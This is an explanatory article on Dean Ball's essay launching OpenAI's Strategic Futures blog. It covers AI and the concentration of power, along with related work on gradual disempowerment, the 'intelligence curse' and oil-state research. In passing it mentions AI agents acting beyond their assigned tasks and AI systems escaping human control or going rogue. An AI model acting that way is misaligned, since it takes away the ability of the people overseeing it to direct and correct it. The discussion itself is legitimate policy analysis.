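# Dean Ball's "These Parchment Barriers" and the launch of OpenAI's Strategic Futures blog

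## The launch of OpenAI's Strategic Futures blog

On August 20, 2026, OpenAI launched a blog for its new Strategic Futures team. The first post was an essay by Dean Ball, who leads the team, on concentration of power, in which one actor or a few can dominate all the others. Ball fears that AI could bring this about by letting governments do without the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whose cooperation they have always needed. The essay is short and closer to a statement of purpose than to research. Ball quotes James Madison and David Hume but cites no studies, sets out six principles for his team's later work, and admits he has many more questions than answers.

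### Two titles and a change of name

Ball's essay exists in two versions that make the same argument. The version on OpenAI's site first appeared as "Introducing AI Futures" and is now titled *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026). Ball also sent the essay to subscribers of his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, as "These Parchment Barriers". The newsletter version adds a cover letter and keeps the blog's original name. Its title comes from a line in Federalist No. 48 that heads both versions. James Madison, one of the main architects of the US Constitution, used the phrase for limits on power that exist only as written text.

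OpenAI dates the post August 20, though some accounts put the launch in September. The cover letter fits the August date, since Ball mentions "today's launch post" and his first six weeks at OpenAI, where he started on July 6.

The team renamed the blog from "AI Futures" to Intelligence Age to prevent confusion with the AI Futures Project, according to a note at the foot of the post. The AI Futures Project is a small research nonprofit led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher. It produced the forecasts *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*. Ball and Kokotajlo wrote an article together on transparency in AI development for Time in October 2024, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Futures Project*.

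The note is undated, but the name changed within six days of the launch. A copy of OpenAI's Indonesian-language blog page saved on August 26 lists the launch post twice, once under each name, with both dated August 20. The page is still headed *Masa Depan AI* (Indonesian for "AI Futures"), the old name, but both posts already carry the new label, so the copy was probably saved during the switch.

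OpenAI had used the new name before. The glossary site EarlyTerms, in its entry *Intelligence Age*, traces the phrase's current use to a September 2024 essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The company then used it in the title of a set of policy proposals, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), published some months before the blog launched. The renaming cleared up one confusion but risked creating a smaller one, because a blog of personal opinions now has the company's slogan as its name.

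### Dean Ball

Before joining OpenAI, Ball worked at think tanks and, for less than four months, in the White House. According to Grace Dille's August 2025 report in the trade publication MeriTalk, he managed a programme on state and local government at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, then studied AI at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, and then briefly held a fellowship at the Foundation for American Innovation. In mid-April 2025 he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy as a senior policy adviser on AI and emerging technology. On August 11 he announced that he had stepped down and was returning to the Foundation.

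In that time he worked on *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House released in July 2025. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, under the three headings of innovation, infrastructure, and diplomacy and security, and describes them as near-term goals the federal government could plausibly achieve. The plan treats AI as a race that the United States must win. Ball has since distanced himself from that idea, saying in Marc Berruezo's interview *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"* (2026) that if he could change one thing about the plan it would be the title, which he never liked.

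People disagree about how much Ball contributed to the plan. Berruezo calls him its principal staff drafter, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) credits him as a co-author. But three White House officials told the New York Post, in a story that SmarterX summarised, that Ball had exaggerated his role. They described him as a junior-to-mid-level analyst whose ideas his superiors regularly ignored.

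The officials' version deserves some suspicion. They spoke anonymously to warn OpenAI that hiring Ball could hurt its standing with the administration, and Ball was by then in an open quarrel with parts of that administration. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense, publicly insulted him on July 19 over his remarks on Chinese AI models, less than two weeks after he started at OpenAI. A year earlier, before any quarrel, Michael Kratsios, who ran the science office, thanked Ball under his own name for "tremendous work on the AI Action Plan". *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a hostile watchdog, also states that Ball was the plan's primary drafter, although the group has a reason to exaggerate his role because it wants to hold him responsible for the plan. Ball most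 likely did much of the writing, but this doesn't establish that he decided what went into the plan, since a staff member can easily draft a document whose main choices other people make.

### The team and its mandate

Ball announced his new job on June 18, 2026, in the newsletter post *That Untravell'd World*. He wrote that the Strategic Futures team would be small and would report to Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

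Its task is to shape what Ball calls frontier AI policy. He lists four subjects under that heading:

- catastrophic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale
- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors
- the effects of AI on the labour market
- the relationship between the frontier labs, governments and society

A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that builds the most capable AI models. People in the field call all of these companies "labs", which can mislead because they are large businesses with many customers.

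The mandate covers public policy, such as proposals for new laws, and OpenAI's internal governance, the rules and procedures by which the company controls its own conduct. Internal governance is a less usual subject for a policy team, and it explains why Ball took the job. He thinks the labs will, almost by necessity, shape or even make some of the most important decisions about governing AI. He had argued this for some time from outside and found that he could not make the idea concrete without seeing how a lab works. He planned to work closely with OpenAI's technical, legal and policy staff, and to recruit people from many disciplines without requiring them to know machine learning or AI policy.

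Axios broke the news of the appointment in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. In a statement to Axios, Kwon said that OpenAI and Ball would not always agree and that the company wanted him to "pressure-test and shape our thinking".

The emphasis changed between June and August. The June announcement does not mention concentration of power by name; the closest item on its list is the last, the relationship between labs, governments and society. In the launch post, Ball gives the team one overarching question: how to restructure a free society so that people keep their rights and agency as transformative AI arrives. He calls concentration of power the largest and most serious category of risk in the long run. It is hard to tell from outside whether the team's daily work also changed, or only how Ball presents it publicly. The older subjects could all fit under the newer question,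 though catastrophic risk fits least well.

When Berruezo asked him about the job in September, Ball said the team imagines millions of possible futures and asks which are better, which to avoid, and what people can do now to steer between them. He added that it was not necessarily the team's place to tell the world which future is desirable. The team plans to publish papers, videos and podcasts as well as blog posts.

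### Whose views the blog carries

A disclaimer above the essay on OpenAI's site says that the post reflects its author's views, and not necessarily those of other OpenAI employees or of the organisation as a whole. It adds that, in general, the blog's posts will convey only their authors' views and will not state OpenAI's positions. Ball left out "in general" when he repeated this to his newsletter subscribers, telling them that it would hold for all future posts. He also told them that he would not be the only author. His post of November 18, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), opens with a similar note.

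The essay therefore doesn't commit OpenAI to anything. If Ball writes that no single company should control the economy, that is the belief of the head of one OpenAI team, not a promise from his employer. Ball blurs this distinction a little by writing "we" almost throughout. Sometimes "we" means his team, as when he describes the principles that will guide its work, and there he speaks as the person in charge. Elsewhere it means something like humanity, or the citizens of free countries, and those passages are his own opinion.

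### The basic terms

Ball leaves most of his terms undefined because many of his readers already follow AI policy. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. The definition concerns only effects, not how a system works inside, whether it resembles a human mind, or whether it outperforms people at everything. Ball also draws on the Industrial Revolution when he predicts that AI will alter the structure of companies, much as the railroad helped give rise to the modern corporation run by professional managers. To illustrate the scale of change in the interview with Berruezo, he said that when he was a baby in 1992, his parents could form a rough idea of life in 2012, but he finds it almost impossible to predict what role people will have in the economy when his eight-month-old son is twenty.

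An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on computers or in the world. An agent asked to find and repair a fault in a program, for example, opens files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes something and tries again, often for hours and with nobody approving each step. Agents were already routine inside the frontier labs when Ball wrote. OpenAI put its research organisation's use of them in mid-August 2026 at 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, though this figure doesn't measure how much the agents achieved. Ball's argument depends heavily on agents, because a chatbot that only answers questions could not replace a tax office or a police force.

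Open-weight and closed models differ in who controls them. A model's weights are the numerical settings, learned in training, that determine how it responds. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough hardware can run the model and change it, and the developer cannot take it back. A closed model's weights stay on servers run by the company or its partners. Customers send requests and receive answers, and the company can refuse a request, watch for misuse or cut a customer off. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed. A prominent open-weight model at the time of the launch was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. According to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026), Moonshot launched it on July 16, 2026 and published the weights on July 27. The model has 2.8 trillion weights. Even at half a byte each, they would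 fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a company, a university or a government is far more likely to have the hardware to run it than a person at home.

The test for concentration of power is domination, which takes more than size. A government with a strong army does not dominate everyone else as long as courts can overrule it, voters can remove it and its soldiers can refuse orders. A company with most of the customers in its market does not dominate either if rivals and regulators can still restrain it. Ball accepts that some actors will always be stronger than others, but he wants to prevent an arrangement in which the rest can no longer push back against a company or a state. Altman voiced a similar worry in August, saying that a world in which a single company or government controlled AI would be "very, very bad".

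The term also covers economic power. Ball told Berruezo that people's preferences, including a preference for dealing with a human when a machine could do the job, will continue to matter only if political and economic power stay spread across society. When asked about the future of work, he said concentration of power was the primary issue there too.

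## What the essay argues, step by step

Ball makes his case in a few paragraphs of continuous prose. It has seven steps:

1. The modern state grew out of long and uneven bargaining between the owners of capital and commodities, the holders of political power, and the people.
2. The people had something to bargain with because states ran on their labour. Soldiers and police supplied force, officials supplied administration, and workers and producers supplied revenue through taxes.
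3. AI may soon supply all three. Autonomous systems could do the work of soldiers and police, software could run much of the bureaucracy, and data centres could produce the income that the state taxes.
4. Rulers may then no longer need a bargain with the whole of society, and the people may keep only a small seat at the table, or none.
5. This could happen while elections continue and the constitution still promises freedom.
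6. Written guarantees alone will therefore not prevent it.
7. The remedy is a balance of power, in which strong actors check one another and none dominates, and probably not the most radical decentralisation imaginable.

The argument depends mostly on a claim about labour. Rulers need many people to carry out their orders, and any of those people can refuse, stall or do the job badly. Rulers therefore have to keep a large number of people at least half willing, which Ball illustrates with Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them. This gives people, even those without a vote, some influence that no law grants. Machines that simply do what their controller tells them would take that influence away.

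Ball doesn't say whether the bargain lapses when AI has replaced any one of soldiers, officials and taxpayers, or only when it has replaced all three. A government that gets its income from data centres can still face a mutiny if its soldiers are human, and a government with an automated army still needs people to work if its only income is taxes on wages. If any one of these dependencies is enough to protect people, the bargain lasts until AI has replaced all three groups.

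An election restrains the loser only if officials, judges and soldiers refuse to obey someone who ignores the count. If machines do these jobs, the election result may depend on whether the person who controls the machines chooses to respect it. Ball doesn't spell this out. He writes only that people can be on their way to disempowerment, the loss of their ability to influence the institutions that govern their lives, even if they keep voting for representatives. He doesn't dismiss written law, and he ends by denying that constitutions are "mere words".

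Ball argues that no company or oligopoly should control the economy or the basic structure of society, and that people should have broad access to AI tools and control over them. But he also rejects a world in which any malicious person can easily harm thousands or millions of others. He adds that AI agents can act beyond their assigned tasks, a danger that spreading power more widely would not remove. A very wide range of arrangements lies between the two extremes he rejects, and he doesn't say where in that range the right balance is.

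### The six principles

Ball offers six principles to guide his team's search for that balance:

1. People should keep their autonomy and opportunities in using AI, even at some cost to security and economic growth.
2. This autonomy depends on people taking responsibility when they misuse the technology.
3. A small but serious group of risks requires collective action, which should be as narrow and modest as possible.
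4. Where possible, the law should strengthen individuals and small organisations and avoid centralising power.
5. Human institutions should keep directing world affairs (human primacy), even if they change in ways that would seem alien today.
6. New mechanisms should make it possible to trace high-stakes AI actions to a responsible human or human-controlled organisation, while leaving people free to use AI anonymously in many other settings. Ball calls this bounded legibility.

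Ball admits that the principles are in some tension but doesn't say which ones conflict. The most obvious conflict is between personal autonomy and collective action against grave risks. The same model might help a biologist design a vaccine and a terrorist design a pathogen. A rule that keeps the model from the terrorist will probably burden the biologist too, and "as narrow as possible" doesn't settle how much burden is acceptable.

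Collective action is also in tension with the wish to avoid centralising power, because whoever enforces the rules gains power over everyone else. Even a sensible safety rule can favour large companies, which can usually afford compliance more easily than small ones. Personal responsibility is hard to reconcile with anonymity, because nobody can hold an unknown user to account. Bounded legibility is Ball's attempt at a compromise between responsibility and anonymity.

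Autonomy and human primacy are harder to reconcile. If people are free to use AI as they like, some will put it in charge of their companies. If those companies beat their rivals, humans could lose control of the economy through a long series of free choices, without anyone breaking a law or seizing power. Ball discussed this problem in an October lecture at Harvard, later adapted into his November post. Although individual autonomy is his first principle, he conceded that many basic tenets of liberalism may have to go if autonomous AI companies start beating human competitors, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

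### Serfs, slaves and bargaining power

History gives us reason to doubt that a state's need for labour protects anyone. For millennia, rulers and landlords depended on the work of serfs and slaves, who nevertheless had few rights and almost no say in government. A state's dependence on labour may be necessary for freedom, but it is not sufficient.

Ball had told part of this history in an interview published in December 2025 by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast. He said that farming put people under the control of whoever owned the land and left them doing backbreaking work. He thought hunter-gatherers had probably lived better, judging by nutrition, bone density and height. He acknowledged that scholars dispute this but found the evidence persuasive.

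One way to repair the argument is to ask what kind of labour a state needs. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and the social contract, draws on the historian Ian Morris, who found that almost all farming societies became hierarchical. Industrial states did better with educated workers, efficient markets and wealthy consumers. They also did better when scientists and entrepreneurs had enough freedom, because it is much harder to force people to invent than to force them to dig.

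Drago and Laine also give an older military example. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite in chariots could carry bronze weapons, and it dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm a significant part of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Armies needed men in both periods, but more men mattered after iron arrived.

A better version of Ball's premise would be that people have bargaining power when they can jointly withhold something that rulers need and cannot easily take by force. He comes close to this when he writes of taxpayers who had to be willing to pay. This version still supports his conclusion, because AI could replace skilled and willing labour as well as drudgery. But it would not cover all of human history, as Ball's does, because labour has given most people much political influence only in some places and mostly in the last two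 or three centuries.

It also doesn't follow that a state that can do without people will exclude them. Rich democracies already give votes, pensions and medical care to millions of retired people, which shows that a government doesn't automatically abandon people when it stops needing their labour. The example is limited, because retired people live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves. But Ball still needs a further premise about why rulers would use their new independence, and he offers only the American Founders' belief that people and organisations tend to seek power.

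Drago and Laine suggest competition between states as a more specific reason. A government that spends its AI income on its citizens may fall behind one that spends it on more AI. This pressure is plausible, though it would be weak if supporting the population cost only a small part of a much larger economy. Even then, Ball's worry would remain, because he is concerned more with people's influence than with their comfort, and people who live well on payments they cannot defend have already lost that influence.

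Ball gives little argument for ranking concentration of power above every other long-run risk. He explains how the risk could arise but never compares it with pandemics, war or AI systems that escape human control. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that a model going rogue and becoming an enemy of humanity seemed unlikely to him, which may be one reason for the ranking. He also holds that no amount of discovery or growth would be worth the loss of long-run autonomy. If so, the harm would be enormous, but to rank the risk he would still need to estimate how likely it is. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on the ranking.

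### Gradual Disempowerment

Ball's mechanism was familiar to people who work on AI risk. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues had published a broader version, *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), about a year and a half earlier. They argued that humanity could permanently lose its influence without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI system plotting to take over.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, cultures and states mostly produce what people want, and give two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human work and thought, which keeps them tied to human interests even when nobody is steering. Kulveit and colleagues think that this reliance may matter more than voting, and that people overlook it because they have never seen a society without it.

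The economy is their clearest example. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and labour has received around 60% of GDP for over a century. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI does the work, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and companies have less reason to serve them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe the state much as Ball does, discussing taxes, the security forces and the legal system where he has taxes, force and bureaucracy. Unlike Ball, they point out that a government has to worry about its soldiers refusing orders and avoid harming the part of the population those soldiers come from. An automated force would remove both restraints, and AI surveillance could stop a protest before it grew.

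They give another reason why voting could lose its meaning. Politicians might rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Elections would still decide who held office, and the winner might respect every rule, but officials would make fewer of the real decisions. This could happen without anyone seizing power. Each ministry or company would hand over a little more work because AI did it better, and those that refused would fall behind.

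This is a problem for Ball's remedy. Kulveit and colleagues consider the objection that states, markets and culture could keep one another in check, but reply that the links between them can also spread the damage. Tobacco companies, for instance, used their wealth for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. Fixing the problem in one system can also move it to another. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, for example, protects people from the market but leaves them dependent on the government.

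A balance of power can therefore hold between strong actors and still leave everyone else out. Medieval kings and barons checked one another, but most serfs gained little from it. An automated state and a few automated companies could also restrain one another without having to answer to the public. Ball's test of domination would rule this out if it protects ordinary people as well as rival powers, and his principles on autonomy and on strengthening small organisations suggest it does. But setting ambition against ambition does not by itself give power to people who have nothing to bargain with, and Ball doesn't explain what would.

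Kulveit and colleagues propose several responses:

- measure the loss of influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes
- require human oversight of critical decisions, and tax AI revenue
- develop faster democratic processes, and AI delegates that represent people's interests

They expect limits on AI to work only temporarily, because the more valuable a forbidden use is, the stronger the incentive to get around the rule. They also admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Ball's essay doesn't offer one either, although his team exists partly to look for one.

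Critics have questioned whether everyone would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages would disappear but points out that some people would still own companies and other assets, and that AI could invest the income for them. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and are few enough to reach an agreement. The notes include a guess that the disempowerment of all humans, if AI systems reliably served human interests, would be about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that did not serve those interests.

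This objection weakens the conclusion of Kulveit and colleagues but supports Ball's. If a small group keeps the wealth and the public offices while everyone else loses influence, that is the concentration of power he fears. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that states have seized property and revoked rights before and could do so again. But that possibility should worry a small shareholder much more than someone who controls the state.

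The same notes recommend leaving the problem for later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. This is a serious objection to working on the subject now, but people's ability to respond would shrink while they waited. Kulveit and colleagues believe this loss could become effectively irreversible. Ball could have used that to make a better argument for ranking this risk first than any he offers.

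Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that people would respond much sooner than these scenarios assume. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it, and that their society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People act on what they expect. For example, customers who fear that a bank will fail can cause the failure by withdrawing their money. The expectation of powerful AI could likewise set off protest and political conflict before the technology arrives.

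Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people would not notice and stop the process. They answer that companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this account leaves little room for organised resistance. The same criticism applies to Ball's seven steps, although Jedlička doesn't discuss him. Soldiers, officials and taxpayers still have leverage today, and they could use it to set conditions before they lose it. It is hard to predict from the incentives alone whether they would do so in time.

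Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's forum post about the paper, asked whether a peaceful loss of relative power would be bad. He noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people regard this as a tragedy. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, and their societies still needed human beings. Barnett's question is still relevant because Ball assumes, without defending it, that no gain could make up for the loss of autonomy. Someone who values welfare more than self-government could accept all seven steps and still choose to give up autonomy for greater welfare.

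### The Intelligence Curse

Drago and Laine's essays, published in April 2025, focus on one part of the problem, the motives of governments and companies. They compare AI with oil. A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people, and it often neglects them because better schools or fairer courts would add little to its revenue. Drago and Laine expect AI to put many governments in a similar position.

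They give two reasons a powerful organisation looks after ordinary people. It may earn a return on them through taxes or profits, or the people may be able to threaten its hold on power by voting or revolting. AI that replaces labour would remove the return and could weaken the threat. They think AI would reduce the incentive to look after people more than oil does. Oil eventually runs out and needs workers to extract it, whereas AI would keep improving and could replace workers throughout the economy, the army and the bureaucracy.

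Some people object that we will always want humans for certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may well prefer human teachers, but a government that no longer profits from educated citizens has little reason to pay for schools. They also address who would buy the products of an automated economy, arguing that companies could sell energy, land, chips and robots to one another and to wealthy individuals, while ordinary consumers made up a shrinking share of buyers.

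The threat of revolt is a better objection, because it has pushed some autocrats to build welfare states. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler can always return to repression, and that surveillance and cheap armed drones could make a revolt hopeless. They accept that culture and institutions also shape what governments do, and that a strong democracy can resist the incentives, as Norway's did after it found oil. Their conclusion is therefore less fatalistic than the word "curse" suggests, though they believe economic incentives usually outweigh other influences in the long run.

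Drago and Laine's remedy has three parts: protect the world against AI catastrophes, spread AI widely, and make institutions more democratic. The order matters for Ball's dilemma between access and safety. Drago and Laine want better defences partly because security threats give governments a reason to centralise control. For instance, a society that can detect and stop an outbreak early has less need to restrict the models that might help someone start one. Ball treats balancing access and safety mostly as a question of how to divide power, and he doesn't discuss how better defences could make it easier.

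Ball cites neither work, so it is unclear how much he took from them. His essay is much shorter and leaves out culture, competition between companies and how a loss of influence in one area can spread to others. He is more explicit than Drago and Laine about the danger of giving everyone powerful tools, and he pays more attention to privacy. He also connects the problem to the older political question of how to divide power, while Kulveit and colleagues write mainly in the language of AI safety. That probably makes his argument easier for lawyers and legislators to follow, who have the authority to act on it.

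### Ball's views before and after the essay

Ball held the central idea before he joined OpenAI. In the December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said economic growth had generally improved people's lives because capital and labour were in balance, and that both this balance and the nation-state depended on technology. He said AI could upset the balance, and imagined a future in which a few people collect rents from jobs the law reserves for humans, such as courtroom lawyer, while most others can offer only personal services such as home care.

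In the December interview, Ball worried mainly about companies, and said that an OpenAI worth $50 trillion would be "a really big problem for us". He compared this with South Korea, where he roughly estimated that 30 families own companies that produce about 60% of GDP. He had entered the field largely to defend open-source AI as a protection against such imbalances, though he acknowledged that he might be wrong about it. In the August essay, the main danger is a state that no longer needs its people, and companies appear mostly in one sentence opposing monopoly and oligopoly. By then Ball had joined one of the companies he had worried about, but the two positions are compatible and the essay doesn't withdraw the earlier one.

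His view of bureaucracy changed more. He told 80,000 Hours that he hoped AI would automate the "massive technocracy" of modern government and leave a much smaller state, closer to the early federal government with its thousand or so employees, in which people made only the political decisions. In August he listed an automated bureaucracy among the things that could free rulers from the need for consent. He now considers it a protection that rulers need other people's cooperation, including that of the officials he had hoped to replace. He may have a way to reconcile these views, for example that courts and legislatures could restrain a small state more easily than a large one, but it isn't in the essay.

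Ball had also expected armies to adopt AI slowly. He thought a current effort to connect military equipment would take 15 to 20 years or more, even if it succeeded, and he doubted that any democratic leader would want to hand control to AI. This is hard to reconcile with his claim in August that states may "soon" be able to project force without cooperative soldiers. According to The Harvard Crimson, he again stressed the slow pace of change in October, saying that people who expected AI to displace humans would have predicted far more joblessness by now, given what the systems can already do. If replacement is slow, Ball's argument about the long run still stands, but people have longer to prepare than the August wording suggests.

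Published responses to the essay are scarce, and the closest is a critique of the October lecture. *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, published in the student magazine The Harvard Salient, agrees with Ball that humans should stay in charge but objects that he gives no good reason for it beyond the fact that they are human. It calls for an account of virtue, of what people should do with their freedom. The August essay also defends autonomy without describing a good life. Many liberals would consider this a strength, since a government that enforces one idea of virtue is a concentration of power.

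The Salient also reports that Ball was prepared to restrict knowledge about AI to a trusted few, and perhaps to nationalise the industry, to preserve human primacy. If this account is right, it is the more damaging of the Salient's two complaints, because either measure would put control of AI in very few hands, the outcome Ball had warned against in August. But the Salient is a hostile critic, and the Crimson's report of the same lecture mentions neither idea.

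## Oil states and governments that do not need taxpayers

Ball suggests that a state could collect the revenue it needs from the output of data centres instead of from its people's work. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait have done much the same with oil for decades, so part of his argument can be checked against experience. Drago and Laine based their comparison of AI with oil on countries like these. Research on oil states gives Ball some support, but less than the comparison implies, because political scientists still disagree about how much oil money changes a government and in which countries.

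### Rentier-state theory

Economists first used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments elsewhere. Hussein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 study of Iran, which defined a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Rent here means income far above what a product costs to make. Hazem Beblawi later added that the money must go directly to the state, and that only a few people can be involved in producing it, while the rest spend it or hand it out. Oil often meets all of these conditions, but coffee usually doesn't, because it earns little rent, most of the money goes to private growers, and the harvest requires many workers.

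The political scientist Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, sorted the reasons why such a state might stay undemocratic into three groups:

- The government uses its money to keep people quiet. It taxes them lightly, so they have less reason to demand a say. It also spends on patronage (jobs and favours for supporters) and can stop independent groups, such as a business class, from forming.
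- The government spends more on soldiers and police, and puts down demands for democracy by force.
- Growth from oil doesn't bring the education and specialised jobs that elsewhere help workers bargain with elites.

The point about taxes is the closest to Ball's. It generalises from early modern England and France, where monarchs' attempts to raise money led to demands for representation. Some specialists doubt that this pattern applies elsewhere. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxpayers in the Middle East had ever demanded an account of how governments used their money. Harsh taxes there caused revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy.

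### The dispute over the evidence

Ross tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government's level of democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether exports of oil and other fuels, as a share of GDP, predicted the score five years later. He controlled for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and how democratic the country already was. Fuel exports predicted lower scores, by about 1.5 points for a country as reliant on them as Kuwait, Angola or Nigeria in the mid-1990s. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits Ball's view that rulers treat people better when they need their labour, since farming employs far more people than drilling.

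Ross was less successful at showing how oil did the damage. If low taxes were the whole explanation, the effect of oil should have disappeared once he added taxes to the calculation, but it shrank by only 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. Ross considered this a crude test, but it leaves most of the effect unexplained. His measure of taxes also combines taxes on company profits with taxes on wages. In his data, a government funded by taxes on AI companies would look like one that taxed its people, so we can't tell from his results whether it would behave like one.

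Ross anticipated the main objection in a footnote to his article. Oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country only with itself at other times, a method known as fixed effects. The method matters because Saudi Arabia differs from Sweden in many ways besides oil, and some of those differences might explain both Saudi Arabia's dependence on oil and its form of monarchy.

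Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, developed this objection with records going back to 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found only eight in which democracy tended to fall as resource income rose, 19 in which it tended to rise, and 26 with no clear pattern. In their main calculation, which covered 163 countries up to 2006 and used fixed effects, more oil income went with more democracy. They concluded that the "resource curse" did not exist.

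Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the calculation on the same data and found that the answer depended on the period. Countries produced hardly any oil for most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth per person in a year before 1918, and only four did in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without it did so at more than twice the producers' rate. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil per person as producers, the other countries became democracies at five times the producers' rate.

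They also found a flaw in the count of 53 countries. Oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world moved much further toward democracy. Comparing oil states only with their own past misses this difference.

Andersen and Ross think the change came from a shift in who received the money. Until the late 1960s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profit from oil outside the West. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. One estimate puts the governments' share of the profits at 50% in the early 1960s and 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove this caused the change, but the timing fits.

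Their reply is convincing about the recent period, but the effect they found isn't large and its size is uncertain. A rise in oil income of $2,618 per person (one standard deviation) lowers a country's democracy score, on a scale of 0 to 100, by 1 point over five years if the recent period is dated from 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated from 1984. Oil accounts for only about 3% of the variation in democracy within the producing countries after 1984. Andersen and Ross believe these figures understate the harm because they combine dictatorships with democracies, and other studies suggest that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies.

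That last point is a problem for Ball, who worries about free societies losing their freedom, and later research hasn't resolved it. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, counted hundreds of studies since 2001, and Climate Diplomacy's *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, which summarizes a review by Ross, lists more durable authoritarian regimes among the harms of oil. Even this effect may not hold everywhere, since according to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Thad Dunning found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. The evidence that oil money helps dictators stay in power is fairly good, but it doesn't show that such money would turn a democracy into a dictatorship.

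### Norway and Kuwait

Norway had been a parliamentary democracy for generations when companies found oil in its part of the North Sea in the late 1960s. It already had political parties, independent courts and strong unions, and the politicians who decided how to use the oil revenue had to win elections. Ross saw no sign that large oil discoveries had harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

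Before oil, Kuwait's rulers also faced a check on their power from the merchants whose trade helped pay for the government. Jill Crystal, whose research Ross cites, found that oil made the governments of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to merchants. The merchants' influence had depended largely on the rulers' need for their money, so it weakened when that need ended. Ball fears that people in general could lose influence in a similar way.

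Strong institutions probably helped protect Norway, but it also relied on oil much less. Its fuel exports in 1995 came to about 13% of GDP, compared with 46% in Kuwait. Norwegians kept working and paying taxes, so their government could never do without them.

Norway was also rich. Ross's model predicts that a new oilfield worth $10 billion a year would lower the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if the average income were $800, but by only 0.16 points if it were $8,000. This offers some reassurance for rich countries, but the difference comes partly from the way Ross entered income into his equations.

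Ball's scenario would combine Kuwait's dependence with Norway's institutions. None of the ten countries that relied most on fuel exports in Ross's data was a long-established democracy when the oil money arrived, so the history of oil doesn't show how that combination would turn out.

### Restrepo's model of an automated economy

A rich country would become as dependent on AI as Kuwait is on oil only if wages shrank to a small part of its economy. In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) worked out conditions under which that would happen. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic.

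He assumes that AI will become able to do every kind of economically valuable work, including physical work, with a finite amount of computing power. He calls this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He also assumes that the world's computing power will keep growing without limit, and that markets are competitive, so workers and the owners of computers each earn what they add to output.

Restrepo then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as energy production, science and perhaps policing, must keep increasing for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps judging court cases, can stay at the same level without holding back growth. A fixed number of people can't supply ever more bottleneck work, so machines eventually do most of it. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, because the computers are more useful elsewhere.

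In the simplest case, in which all work is bottleneck work, the economy ends up with this formula:

output = A × (Q + H)

Workers receive H / (Q + H) of all income, where Q is the total amount of computing power and H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers. H stays the same if the workforce does, while Q keeps growing. Workers receive half of all income when Q equals H, 10% when Q is nine times H, and 1% when Q is 99 times H.

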